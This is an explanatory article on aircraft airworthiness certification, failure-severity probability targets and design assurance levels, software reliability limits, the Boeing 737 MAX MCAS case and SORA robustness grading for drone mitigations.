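# Airworthiness and mitigation robustness in aircraft safety, and their application to autonomous systems

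## What airworthiness means and how it is granted

Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness to fly safely. Aviation authorities judge it by comparing the aircraft with a design they have approved and by checking its condition. An airliner, helicopter or private aeroplane normally needs a certificate of airworthiness before it may fly. If it later stops being airworthy, it must stay on the ground until the problem is fixed.

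The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the international airworthiness rules in Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The current edition, *Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2022), defines an aircraft as airworthy if it matches the design that an authority has approved and is "in a condition for safe operation". The same test applies to an engine, a propeller or a part. Since 26 November 2026 it has also applied to the remote pilot station, the equipment from which a pilot flies an uncrewed aircraft, or drone.

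### Two conditions, and a military alternative

An aircraft can meet either half of ICAO's definition and fail the other. For example, an aeroplane that matched every drawing when it left the factory may, after some hundreds of landings, have main tyres worn down to the cord. If the tyres are of the approved type and correctly fitted, the aeroplane still conforms to its design, but it is not in a condition to take off safely.

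If the owner of a well-kept aeroplane replaces a seat bracket with a thicker one made in a home workshop, the aeroplane no longer conforms to its approved design, because no authority has seen the new bracket's drawings or any test results. The new bracket may well be stronger, but the aeroplane is not airworthy until someone with the power to approve the change has done so.

The second case matters because a manufacturer tests only a few aircraft, while the public flies in hundreds of others. The test results apply to those others only as far as they match the tested aircraft. If an aircraft has an unapproved part, the results no longer cover it, even if the part is good.

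An aircraft that conforms to its approved design can still be unsafe if the design is faulty. SKYbrary's *Airworthiness*, an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, lists deficiencies in the original certification among the threats to airworthiness, along with fatigue, corrosion and maintenance errors discovered only long afterwards. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reformed its certification process. SKYbrary reports that the FAA now delegates less responsibility to manufacturers and oversees them more closely.

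The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA02 Draft for NPA*, a 2025 draft of the British armed forces' glossary of air safety terms, defines airworthiness as the ability of an air system to operate, in flight and on the ground, without significant hazard to aircrew, ground crew, passengers or third parties. Third parties are people with no part in the flight, such as those who live under its route. A later draft, the Authority's *MAA Master Glossary* (2026), would replace the list of people with "first, second and third parties". In both drafts, an "air system" can include equipment away from the aircraft, such as a drone's command unit and datalinks.

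ICAO's *Annex 8* (2022), a summary of the standards, also lists the protection of other aircraft, third parties and property among their purposes. But the ICAO definition mentions none of these. This difference matters in practice because an inspector can check ICAO's two conditions against drawings and maintenance records, whereas "significant hazard" requires a judgement about who might be hurt and how badly. With nobody on board, that judgement is almost entirely about people on the ground and in other aircraft.

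### The chain of approvals

Several countries may share responsibility for one aircraft. The State of Design has jurisdiction over the organisation that holds the design, the State of Manufacture has jurisdiction over the organisation that carries out final assembly, and the State of Registry is the country where the aircraft is registered. An airliner designed in Canada, assembled in the United States and registered in Kenya would have a different country in each role.

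| Step | Who is responsible | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness code | Each state, which writes its own or adopts another's | The requirements for a class of aircraft |
| Type certificate | State of Design | One design |
| Production approval | The state with jurisdiction over the manufacturer | The manufacturer's ability to build true copies of the design |
| Certificate of airworthiness | Normally the State of Registry | One individual aircraft |
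| Continuing airworthiness | State of Registry, with information from the State of Design | The aircraft's condition throughout its working life |
| Airworthiness directive | Usually the State of Design first, then the State of Registry | A compulsory inspection, modification or new limit for aircraft in service |

The airworthiness code holds the engineering detail that Annex 8 leaves out, such as how strong a wing must be or how well an aeroplane must climb after an engine fails. For large aeroplanes, the European code is CS-25 and the American one is Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. ICAO requires that a design have no feature that makes it unsafe in the conditions reasonably expected during its life. Those conditions exclude extremes that pilots can avoid by following procedures or that are so rare that designing for them would demand more than experience has shown necessary.

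When a new design makes the requirements of the existing airworthiness code inappropriate or inadequate, the state must apply others that give at least an equivalent level of safety. It must also withhold approval, even if an aircraft meets every written requirement, when it knows or suspects that the aircraft has dangerous features the code does not cover.

The type certificate comes next. The applicant, normally the manufacturer, submits the drawings, specifications and reports that define the design and show that it meets the code. The authority decides which inspections, ground tests and flight tests it needs, and issues the certificate once it has "satisfactory evidence". ICAO defines that phrase as whatever documents or activities the state accepts as sufficient, so much depends on the authority's competence. *Certification by EASA* explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency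 (EASA) carries out design certification tasks on behalf of EU member states.

A type certificate covers a fixed design. Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the basic law of European aviation safety, also requires certification for changes to a certified design. This applies to both new software and new wing tips, which raises the question of whether retraining a function that learns from data counts as such a change.

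If a manufacturer applies for type certification of a remotely piloted aircraft on or after 26 November 2026, the certification must include the remote pilot station and the command and control link as well as the airframe. The command and control link is the data link the pilot uses to manage the flight.

Before granting a manufacturer a production approval, the authority examines the production data, inspects the factory and checks that a quality system will ensure every product is airworthy when it is released, including anything supplied by subcontractors. The manufacturer must also keep records that allow an investigator to trace the origin of each part.

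An authority assesses an individual aircraft, identified by its registration and serial number, only when deciding whether to issue a certificate of airworthiness. Article 14 of the European regulation, reproduced in EASA's *Airworthiness and environmental protection* (2018), requires this certificate for each aircraft. The applicant must show that the aircraft matches the certified design and is in condition for safe operation, the same two conditions as in ICAO's definition.

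ICAO's standard certificate form describes the aircraft as airworthy on the condition that its owner maintains it and its crew operates it within the stated limits. The form for a remotely piloted aircraft also has spaces for the type of pilot station and the permitted data links, because the certificate has to cover the whole system.

Continuing airworthiness is the set of processes that keep an aircraft in line with its requirements and safe to operate throughout its life in service. These processes are maintenance, inspection, repair and the correction of faults that were unknown when the authority approved the design. To keep the certificate valid, the State of Registry must require either periodic inspections or an approved inspection system that works at least as well. In the EU, every aircraft also undergoes a regular audit that leads to an airworthiness review certificate, according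 to SKYbrary.

Reports of faults and malfunctions must also go from the countries where aircraft are registered to the organisation responsible for the design. The State of Design must have a system for receiving these reports and deciding whether to act. ICAO requires this for aeroplanes over 5,700 kg, for helicopters over 3,175 kg and, since 26 November 2026, for remotely piloted aeroplanes and helicopters.

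If action is necessary, instructions go back to the States of Registry, often as an airworthiness directive. A directive might require operators to replace a part, inspect for cracks or observe a lower speed limit. Each State of Registry adopts the instruction directly or assesses it and takes appropriate action. A crack found in one aircraft can therefore lead to an inspection of every aircraft of that type worldwide.

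An aircraft that ceases to be airworthy may not operate until it is airworthy again, with one exception. If it is damaged away from its repair base, the State of Registry may, in exceptional circumstances, allow a non-commercial flight to a place where engineers can restore it. The aircraft is still not airworthy during that flight, so the state controls the risk by setting conditions that limit what the aircraft may do.

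### Approving the flight as well as the aircraft

Approving an aircraft is separate from approving an operation. In conventional aviation, a certificate of airworthiness alone does not allow an airline to carry paying passengers. The airline normally also needs an operator's certificate, and its pilots need licences. European drone law allows stricter requirements in one of these areas to offset looser requirements in another.

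A *hazard* is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a drone battery that can fail in flight. A *failure condition* is the effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft or its occupants. If the battery fails and all the rotors stop, the failure condition is a total loss of lift. Engineers rank failure conditions by severity and use the ranking to set, among other things, the design assurance level, which specifies how rigorously a manufacturer must develop the equipment.

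*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A *mitigation* is any measure that lowers either. A second battery makes it less likely that an aircraft will fall, a parachute makes the fall less harmful, and a route over empty fields makes it less likely that anyone is underneath. What authorities call a mitigation's *robustness* depends partly on how well the operator has shown that it works.

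Some invented round numbers show how much the route can matter. For a drone that falls at random, the expected number of people struck per flight hour is roughly

*crashes per flight hour × people per square metre × area struck in square metres.*

Suppose the drone crashes once in 1,000 flight hours and each crash sweeps an area of 10 square metres. Over farmland with one person per square kilometre, it would strike an average of 0.001 × 0.000001 × 10 people per flight hour, or one person in 100 million hours. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would strike one in 20,000 hours. To make the town flight as safe as the farmland flight by engineering alone, the manufacturer would have to cut the crash rate by a factor of 5,000. This calculation ignores the shelter of roofs and trees and assumes that people are evenly spread, but correcting for these would not close the gap.

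Flying over empty land does little to make an airliner safer, because its passengers are on board wherever it crashes. Nearly all of its safety has to come from making crashes extremely rare, which is why its airworthiness code is strict. Holding a small drone over farmland to the same code would cost a great deal and protect almost nobody. ICAO recommends more generally that states set both their airworthiness requirements and the rigour of their checks in proportion to risk. However, the case for a less strict drone code considers only people on the ground. A drone over empty land could still collide with a low-flying helicopter, so collision risk needs a separate assessment.

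The EU built this reasoning into three categories of drone operation, which it established in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019). The United Kingdom kept them after leaving the EU, and its current wording is in the CAA's *Article 3 Categories of UAS operations*, a text from the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator. ("UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft system, the drone together with its control equipment.)

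- **Open.** The operator needs no authorisation before the flight but has to stay within fixed limits. The trade publication DroneLife (2021) gives these as keeping the drone in sight, flying no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres) and staying within a maximum mass, which is 25 kg.
- **Specific.** The operator normally needs an operational authorisation, which the authority grants on the basis of a risk assessment. For certain standard scenarios a declaration is enough, and some operators hold a certificate that lets them approve their own flights.
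- **Certified.** The drone needs certification, the operator needs certification and, where applicable, the remote pilot needs a licence, much as in crewed aviation.

The specific category departs furthest from traditional practice. *Regulation 2019/945 on UAS and third-country operators of UAS* requires a drone in this category that needs no certification to have whatever technical features the authorisation, the standard scenario or the operator's own certificate prescribes. Two operators with identical drones can therefore face quite different requirements if one inspects a pipeline in open country and the other films above a city street.

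The certified category is for operations in which a failure could do the most harm. It includes carrying people, carrying dangerous goods that would put third parties at high risk in an accident, and flying over crowds with a drone that measures at least three metres, the threshold set in *Regulation 2019/947*. An authority can also require a certified drone for an operation in the specific category if it concludes that nothing less would adequately control the risk. A drone that needs certification is subject to the same European regulations on design, production and continuing airworthiness as crewed aircraft.

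## How failure severity sets probability targets and design assurance levels

The main airworthiness rule for the equipment and systems of large aeroplanes is section 1309 (CS 25.1309 in Europe and § 25.1309 in the United States). Under this rule, the worse the effect of a failure, the less often the failure may happen. The severity also sets the design assurance level (DAL).

The current American text took effect on 26 September 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised criteria that dated from 1970 and brought them close to EASA's. The FAA also issued *System Design and Analysis* (2024), known as AC 25.1309-1B, which describes one acceptable way to comply. A manufacturer may propose another.

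### Severity classes and their limits

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
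| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion | A |

The regulation states the probability targets only in words, such as "remote" and "extremely improbable", and the guidance gives the numbers. A remote condition is unlikely to occur on any single aeroplane during its working life but may occur several times across a fleet. An extremely improbable condition is not expected to occur in the combined lives of all aeroplanes of the type.

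The limits are stated as orders of magnitude because data on component failures are rough. The FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to twice the limit for a remote condition and up to three times the limit for the two rarer classes. It requires no calculation for minor conditions.

During the 2024 rulemaking, Canada's aviation authority wanted any death to make a failure catastrophic rather than hazardous. The FAA refused, citing long-standing practice and consistency with Europe, so the criterion is still "multiple" deaths, meaning two or more. The FAA also rejected an industry request to count only the aeroplane's occupants, so the analysis must include failures that could kill a mechanic beside the aircraft.

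A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight. A bolt that breaks once in ten billion hours would satisfy the probability limit, but the design would still not comply if that break alone would bring the aeroplane down.

A "single failure" includes any group of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If two pumps draw power from one cable and the cable breaks, the loss of both pumps therefore counts as a single failure. The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen, but it does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for it.

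If experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion does not make the design compliant.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA, the British civil aviation authority reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 per cent of them came from hazards in the design of systems. The target for all such hazards together was therefore one accident in 10 million hours.
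3. Checking that every hazard on an aircraft added up to less than this total proved impractical. The authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

*0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour, or one in a billion.*

The International Federation of Airworthiness equates the starting figure of one fatal accident per million hours with roughly one per long human lifetime, since 100 years is about 876,000 hours.

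Two of the three inputs were rough estimates, and the third was assumed for convenience. A modern airliner with highly integrated electronics could have more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and 300 of them at the limit would triple the total risk. Even 100 conditions at the limit would be expected to cause six accidents in a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours. A single such condition would be expected to occur 0.06 times in those 60 million hours, which fits the description "not anticipated to occur".

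Real designs do better than this if most of their failure conditions are well below the probability limit. The FAA does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate, and says it has kept them because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. That record reflects the whole method, including engineers' judgement and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, so it does not show that one in a billion is the right number on its own.

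### From hazard assessment to fault tree

The detailed methods are in two standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A covers safety assessment.

The airliner and failure rates in this example are invented. A primary computer moves the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. If that computer stops, a backup takes over.

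The first step is a **functional hazard assessment**. Early in the project, before the design is settled, engineers list each function and work out what would happen if it were lost or went wrong. For pitch control they might record:

- **Loss of both computers:** catastrophic, because the crew could not continue to fly and land safely.
- **Loss of the primary computer alone:** major, because the backup gives coarser control and the pilots have significantly more to do.
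- **A wrong command to the elevators:** also catastrophic, but with different causes, so it needs a separate analysis.

Engineers then build a **fault tree**, with one failure condition at the top and the combinations of failures that could cause it below. For example, the aircraft loses both computers only if the primary fails while the backup is not working.

Suppose the primary fails once in 100,000 hours. The backup fails only once in a million hours, but nobody notices, because it does nothing until it is needed. This is a *latent* failure. If mechanics test the backup every 50 flight hours, the chance that it is already dead when needed is at most 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. The probability of losing both is then

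*1/100,000 per hour × 1/20,000 = 1 in 2 billion flight hours.*

This is half the permitted rate. If mechanics tested the backup only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it had already failed when needed would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the resulting rate would rise to 1 in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. The safety argument therefore depends on the test interval, and the manufacturer must require airlines to carry out these checks when normal servicing would not cover them.

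The 2024 rule adds requirements for a pair of failures like this one, where either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical. With the hidden failure present, the chance of catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. The hidden failures that could combine with any one visible failure must have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The invented design meets both numerical limits, although the primary computer is right at the first.

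These extra limits rule out designs that would pass the one-in-a-billion test. In an FAA example, one part fails once in 10 million hours, and another failure occurs four times per million hours and can stay hidden for 1,000 hours. The probability of both on a 2.5-hour flight is one in a billion, or 0.4 in a billion per hour. The design is still not allowed, because the hidden failure is present 0.4 per cent of the time and the limit is 0.1 per cent. The FAA acknowledged that, before the change, its rules did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane that could fly with a hidden failure and be one more failure away from disaster.

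Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent. If both computers shared a power supply that failed once in 10 million hours, loss of pitch control would be 200 times as likely as calculated, and the design would also break the single-failure rule.

Engineers therefore look for shared causes separately. They inspect each zone of the aeroplane for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, and they study outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres. They also look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect both computers at once. These mistakes are the hardest to deal with, because a specification mistake has no failure rate to put in the tree.

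### Assigning the levels

Manufacturers deal with such mistakes through *development assurance*. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), which takes its definitions from the European edition of ARP4754B, defines this as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. It may cause a failure but is not itself one.

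The DAL sets how much of this work is necessary. The most severe failure condition a function contributes to determines its DAL. Pitch control on the invented airliner is level A because losing it is catastrophic.

The manufacturer then assigns a DAL to each *item*, a defined piece of software or hardware that the analysis treats as one unit. The standards call a function's level the function development assurance level (FDAL) and an item's level the item development assurance level (IDAL).

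If both computers run the same program, one error could stop both at once. The backup doesn't protect against that error, so the program must be level A.

The manufacturer could instead have two teams write different programs independently. ARP4754B then gives it a choice:

- one program at level A and the other at level C or higher; or
- both programs at level B.

The pitch control function and the requirements that both teams work from stay at level A. If those requirements omit a situation, both programs may mishandle it in the same way. The primary program could not go below level C, because its failure alone is a major failure condition.

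In a comment that EASA published during an earlier revision of its guidance, Airbus agreed that a manufacturer can take credit for a system's architecture in this way, and argued that assigning a DAL is not a safety objective. Level A specifies how much development work the manufacturer must do, not the probability that the result will fail.

DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA, sets out most of that work for software. It lists objectives for planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and change control. One objective is that the code complies with the detailed requirements written for it.

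| DAL | DO-178C objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Every condition, showing that each can change the decision on its own |
| B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | 62 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | No requirement |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but that count understates how much stricter level A is. Level A requires more thorough tests, and someone other than the developer must check more of the work.

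For example, a program may raise the spoilers, panels that help an aeroplane slow down after landing, if the wheels are on the ground *and* the engines are at idle. At level C, one test with both conditions true is enough, because it runs the instruction. Level B adds a test in which the spoilers stay down. Level A needs at least three tests to show that each condition affects the result: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheel condition false and one with only the engine condition false. The tests have to come from the requirements, so code that no test reaches may be unnecessary or may point to a missing requirement. Measuring which code and conditions the tests exercise reveals much less about a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers instead of written decisions.

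### Why software has a level instead of a failure rate

A manufacturer can estimate how often a pump wears out by running many pumps. Software does not wear out; any error is present from the first day, and the program gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same inputs in the same circumstances.

Software has a failure rate in one sense, which is how often the aircraft meets the circumstances that trigger an error. But an engineer would need to know about the error to calculate that rate, and would then correct the error instead.

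The FAA still regards exhaustive testing, which tries every possible input, as appropriate for simple equipment, but considers it impossible or impractical for complex systems. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than 580,000 years, even if the program kept no memory of earlier inputs.

The alternative is statistical testing, in which engineers run the software under realistic conditions and count failures. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it survives *t* hours without a failure is

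*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

If the test ends with no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996/*t*, or about 3/*t*.

To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the software would have to run for about three billion hours without failing. Running continuously, one computer would need 342,000 years and a hundred computers about 3,400 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

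The method is practical for less severe failures. A hundred computers could support the limit for a major condition, 1 in 100,000 hours, in about four months, but they would need 34 years for a hazardous condition.

These figures are also optimistic, because they depend on the test conditions matching real flying, including its rare events, and on the engineers noticing every failure. Strictly, the count begins again whenever the developers correct an error, because the corrected program is a new one.

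Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the possible ways round this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to use reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how failures become rarer as developers fix errors. Butler and Finelli found that these models also needed excessive testing.

Another approach was to run several programs written by separate teams. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But to confirm independence by experiment, engineers would have to measure how often both fail together, which takes about as long as testing directly for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

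In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is evidence against assuming independence, and a good reason for ARP4754B to lower the DAL of independent items by only a limited amount and not to multiply software failure probabilities.

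Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what an observer should believe about software that has not failed, if the observer began with almost no opinion about its failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

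After 10,000 hours without failure, the software has a 50% chance of running another 10,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 90,000. An observer who wants much greater confidence must have had strong grounds for it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible grounds, including experience with similar products and mathematical proof, and judged that none could at the time justify claiming a failure probability near one in a billion. They advised designers to avoid systems that depend on such a claim.

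Aviation authorities require level A software where a failure would be catastrophic, and they permit catastrophic failures only once in a billion hours. One objection to this scheme is that nobody has measured how often level A software fails, or shown that meeting 71 objectives makes it a hundred times as reliable as meeting 69. Rigorous development may be good practice without being evidence of any particular failure rate, and DO-178C itself warns engineers not to derive a failure rate from a software level.

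In *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby offered a way to justify calling a software failure "extremely improbable" without three billion hours of testing. He argued that rigorous development gives reason to believe that software contains no serious errors. Let *p* be the probability that this is true. Software with no such errors never fails because of them, so the chance of getting through the fleet's entire life without a failure is at least *p*. If experts can justify a *p* of 0.99, they have good reason not to expect the failure in the life of the fleet, which is what "extremely improbable" means.

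The reply explains how process evidence could support the kind of claim the rule requires, but *p* is then difficult to justify. An expert's 0.99 is a judgement about a development process, and the best check on it is the record of earlier software developed in the same way. For conventional aircraft software, that record is long and mostly good, but there have been failures. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one unit had sent bad data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow, in a pattern that the flight control computers' filtering method could not handle. It was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft.

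Testing would have been very unlikely to find such a rare combination. Checking the code against its requirements would not have helped either, because the weakness was in the method the designers had specified.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The severity ratings in the hazard assessment determine the probability limit, whether a single failure is acceptable, and the design assurance level (DAL). One of the ratings for the Boeing 737 MAX was based on a mistaken assumption about pilots.

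The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When an angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aeroplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

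On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading activated MCAS, killing 157 people.

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as *major*, according to a 2019 safety recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the control column and promptly readjust the tail, all without exceptional skill or strength.

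Boeing had tested this assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail, without the sensor failure that might cause it. In the accidents, the bad sensor reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple simultaneous warnings would affect the pilots' response.

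The major rating made the single sensor acceptable, because one failure may cause a major condition as long as the condition occurs no more than about once in 100,000 hours. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out depending on one sensor, however reliable it was. A hazardous rating would have required a rate of no more than once in 10 million hours, which would be very hard to show for one sensor exposed to birds, ice and maintenance damage.

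Indonesia's transport safety committee traced this chain in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. It found that Boeing's assumptions about crew response were consistent with industry guidelines but were wrong. Boeing had judged a single sensor adequate because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit. The committee also listed causes outside the design, including a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor and poor coordination between the pilots.

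Boeing had also changed MCAS during development. It first intended the system for high speeds, with a limit of 0.6 degrees of tail movement per activation. It later extended the system to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot stopped adjusting the tail. Boeing reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would cancel each one.

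A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing had expected pilots to respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, six years before the first crash, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". That was one pilot on one occasion, but it contradicted the assumption behind the rating.

The software did what its requirements specified, so more rigorous coding would not have prevented either accident. A higher severity rating would have led Boeing to a different design. By the time the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and stayed off if they disagreed. It could activate only once for each high-angle event, and the pilot could always overcome it with the control column.

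In guidance adopted in 2007 and reproduced in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA noted that authorities had sometimes accepted designs known to contribute to pilot error because they expected training or procedures to compensate. It warned that this was often inappropriate.

The FAA's 2024 guidance is stricter about relying on pilots, partly because Congress told the agency in 2020 to emphasise documenting failure modes and pilot response times. If a safety assessment relies on the crew, the FAA now expects the manufacturer to verify that the aeroplane gives the necessary warning, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The manufacturer must also consider what happens if pilots act late or not at all.

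The agency still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. Once a manufacturer has shown that the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilot will act successfully. A fault tree can therefore include an estimated failure rate for every sensor and computer but none for the pilot.

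## How the robustness of a mitigation is determined

An airliner manufacturer has to show how rarely each dangerous failure will happen. For a drone in the specific category, authorities instead normally give each safety measure a *robustness* grade of low, medium or high.

The grades come from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step method for working out what an operator must show before a drone may fly. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA. The EU's version of SORA 2.5 is in EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which contains accepted methods and guidance for applying the European drone regulation.

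### Integrity, assurance and the lower-level rule

*Integrity* is how much a mitigation reduces risk. *Assurance* is the degree of certainty that it achieves that reduction. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a slide presentation, describes them as "safety gain" and "method of proof". A parachute that makes a crash 99 per cent less likely to kill someone has high integrity even if nobody has tested it. Test reports would raise its assurance but not its integrity.

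The table gives the robustness that results from each combination:

| Integrity of the mitigation | If assurance is low | If assurance is medium | If assurance is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Low |

Robustness equals the lower of the two levels. An excellent parachute supported only by the operator's claims therefore gets the same robustness level as a weak one with excellent test reports.

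SORA applies the same grading to its operational safety objectives, which are requirements on matters such as design, maintenance and crew training. In machine learning, "robustness" instead means how stable a model's output stays when its input is disturbed or unusual.

### What each level of assurance requires

| Assurance | What the applicant does | What the authority does before approval |
|---|---|---|
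| Low | Declares that the mitigation has the required integrity | May ask for evidence |
| Medium | Makes the same declaration and refers to supporting evidence | Receives the evidence, unless the applicant used a method that EASA has published |
| High | Submits the claim for verification | Verifies the claim, or has a designated entity do so |

Even at low assurance, an applicant must achieve the required integrity. The applicant must also have any necessary evidence, because the authority can ask for it later.

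The exception for published methods makes medium robustness closer to low, because the authority may approve the flight at either level without seeing any test results. At medium level, however, the applicant has followed a method EASA has already examined and must hold the evidence that method requires.

SORA gives each operation a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI, which rises with the risk. The lightest check is for operations at SAIL I or II in which the pilot keeps the drone in sight. For these, the authority may check only a table in which the operator lists how it meets each requirement, and can authorise the flight without reading the operations manual.

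These definitions are general, and the detailed criteria for each mitigation override them. The criteria can also split verification between authorities. EASA verifies the design of a drone or its components, while the national authority verifies the operator's procedures and the crew's competence.

### Softening the impact

M2 is SORA's label for anything that makes a crash less harmful to people on the ground. Parachutes are the usual example, but a frangible airframe, which breaks up on impact, can also qualify. Without such a mitigation, SORA assumes that most impacts with a person are fatal.

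M2 has no low robustness level, so a parachute supported only by a declaration does not reduce the assessed ground risk, however good the parachute is.

| What the applicant must show | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The device cuts the risk to people by about 90% | The device cuts it by about 99% |
| Activation | The device still works after any probable failure that could cause a crash | Same, and any activation is automatic |
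| Side effects | A fault in the device, such as opening by accident, does not make the operation less safe | Same |
| Proof of the design | The designer has evidence from tests, analysis, simulation, inspection, design review or experience | EASA verifies the design and issues a design verification report |
| Procedures | The operator validates them against an accepted standard and shows that they work, for example in flight tests | The authority or its designated entity also verifies them |
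| Training | Crew and maintenance staff complete relevant training | The authority or its designated entity also validates the syllabus and checks the crew's competence |

The applicant must meet every row that applies. A parachute that passes all its tests does not reach medium robustness if the crew has not been trained to release it. A passive feature such as a frangible airframe needs no activation, so the criteria for activation and crew training do not apply.

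EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2023) sets out a way to reach the medium level. The applicant has to support three claims: the device reduces the effect of an impact, it works reliably when the operator loses control of the drone, and it adds no new risk.

A designer can reduce the effect of a crash by shrinking the *critical area*, the area in which a crashing drone would be expected to hit anyone standing on the ground. SORA 2.5 assumes a critical area of 65 square metres for a drone up to 3 metres across and 650 for one up to 8 metres. The designer of a 4-metre drone would therefore have to reduce it from 650 square metres to 65.

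The alternative is to reduce *lethality*, the chance that an impact with a person kills, to 10 per cent or less. EASA accepts an impact energy below 175 joules as showing this. It also accepts a chance of no more than 30 per cent that the impact causes a serious injury, defined as level 3 or above on a scale developed for car crashes. A designer can combine the two approaches if

*lethality × (claimed critical area ÷ original critical area) ≤ 0.1.*

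Halving the area and reducing lethality to 20 per cent would be enough.

A 5 kg drone that hits the ground at 30 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 5 × 30², or 2,250 joules. A parachute that slows it to 5 metres per second reduces that energy to about 63 joules, well below the limit.

But a parachute drifts with the wind, so in a wind of 8 metres per second the drone would also move sideways at about that speed. Its energy would then be ½ × 5 × (5² + 8²), or about 223 joules. This parachute passes only in winds below about 6.7 metres per second, and the designer must state that limit.

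Drift also changes where the drone lands. In an EASA example, a multirotor flying at 10 metres per second, 113 metres up, needs a safety margin of 49 metres around its flight area if it simply falls. EASA's formula for a parachute is

*margin = flight speed × opening time + wind speed × height ÷ descent speed.*

With a parachute that opens in one second, a wind of 6 metres per second and a descent speed of 5 metres per second, the margin is about 146 metres. The operator then has to count the people in a much larger area, so a parachute can make each impact less dangerous but increase the number of people who might be hit.

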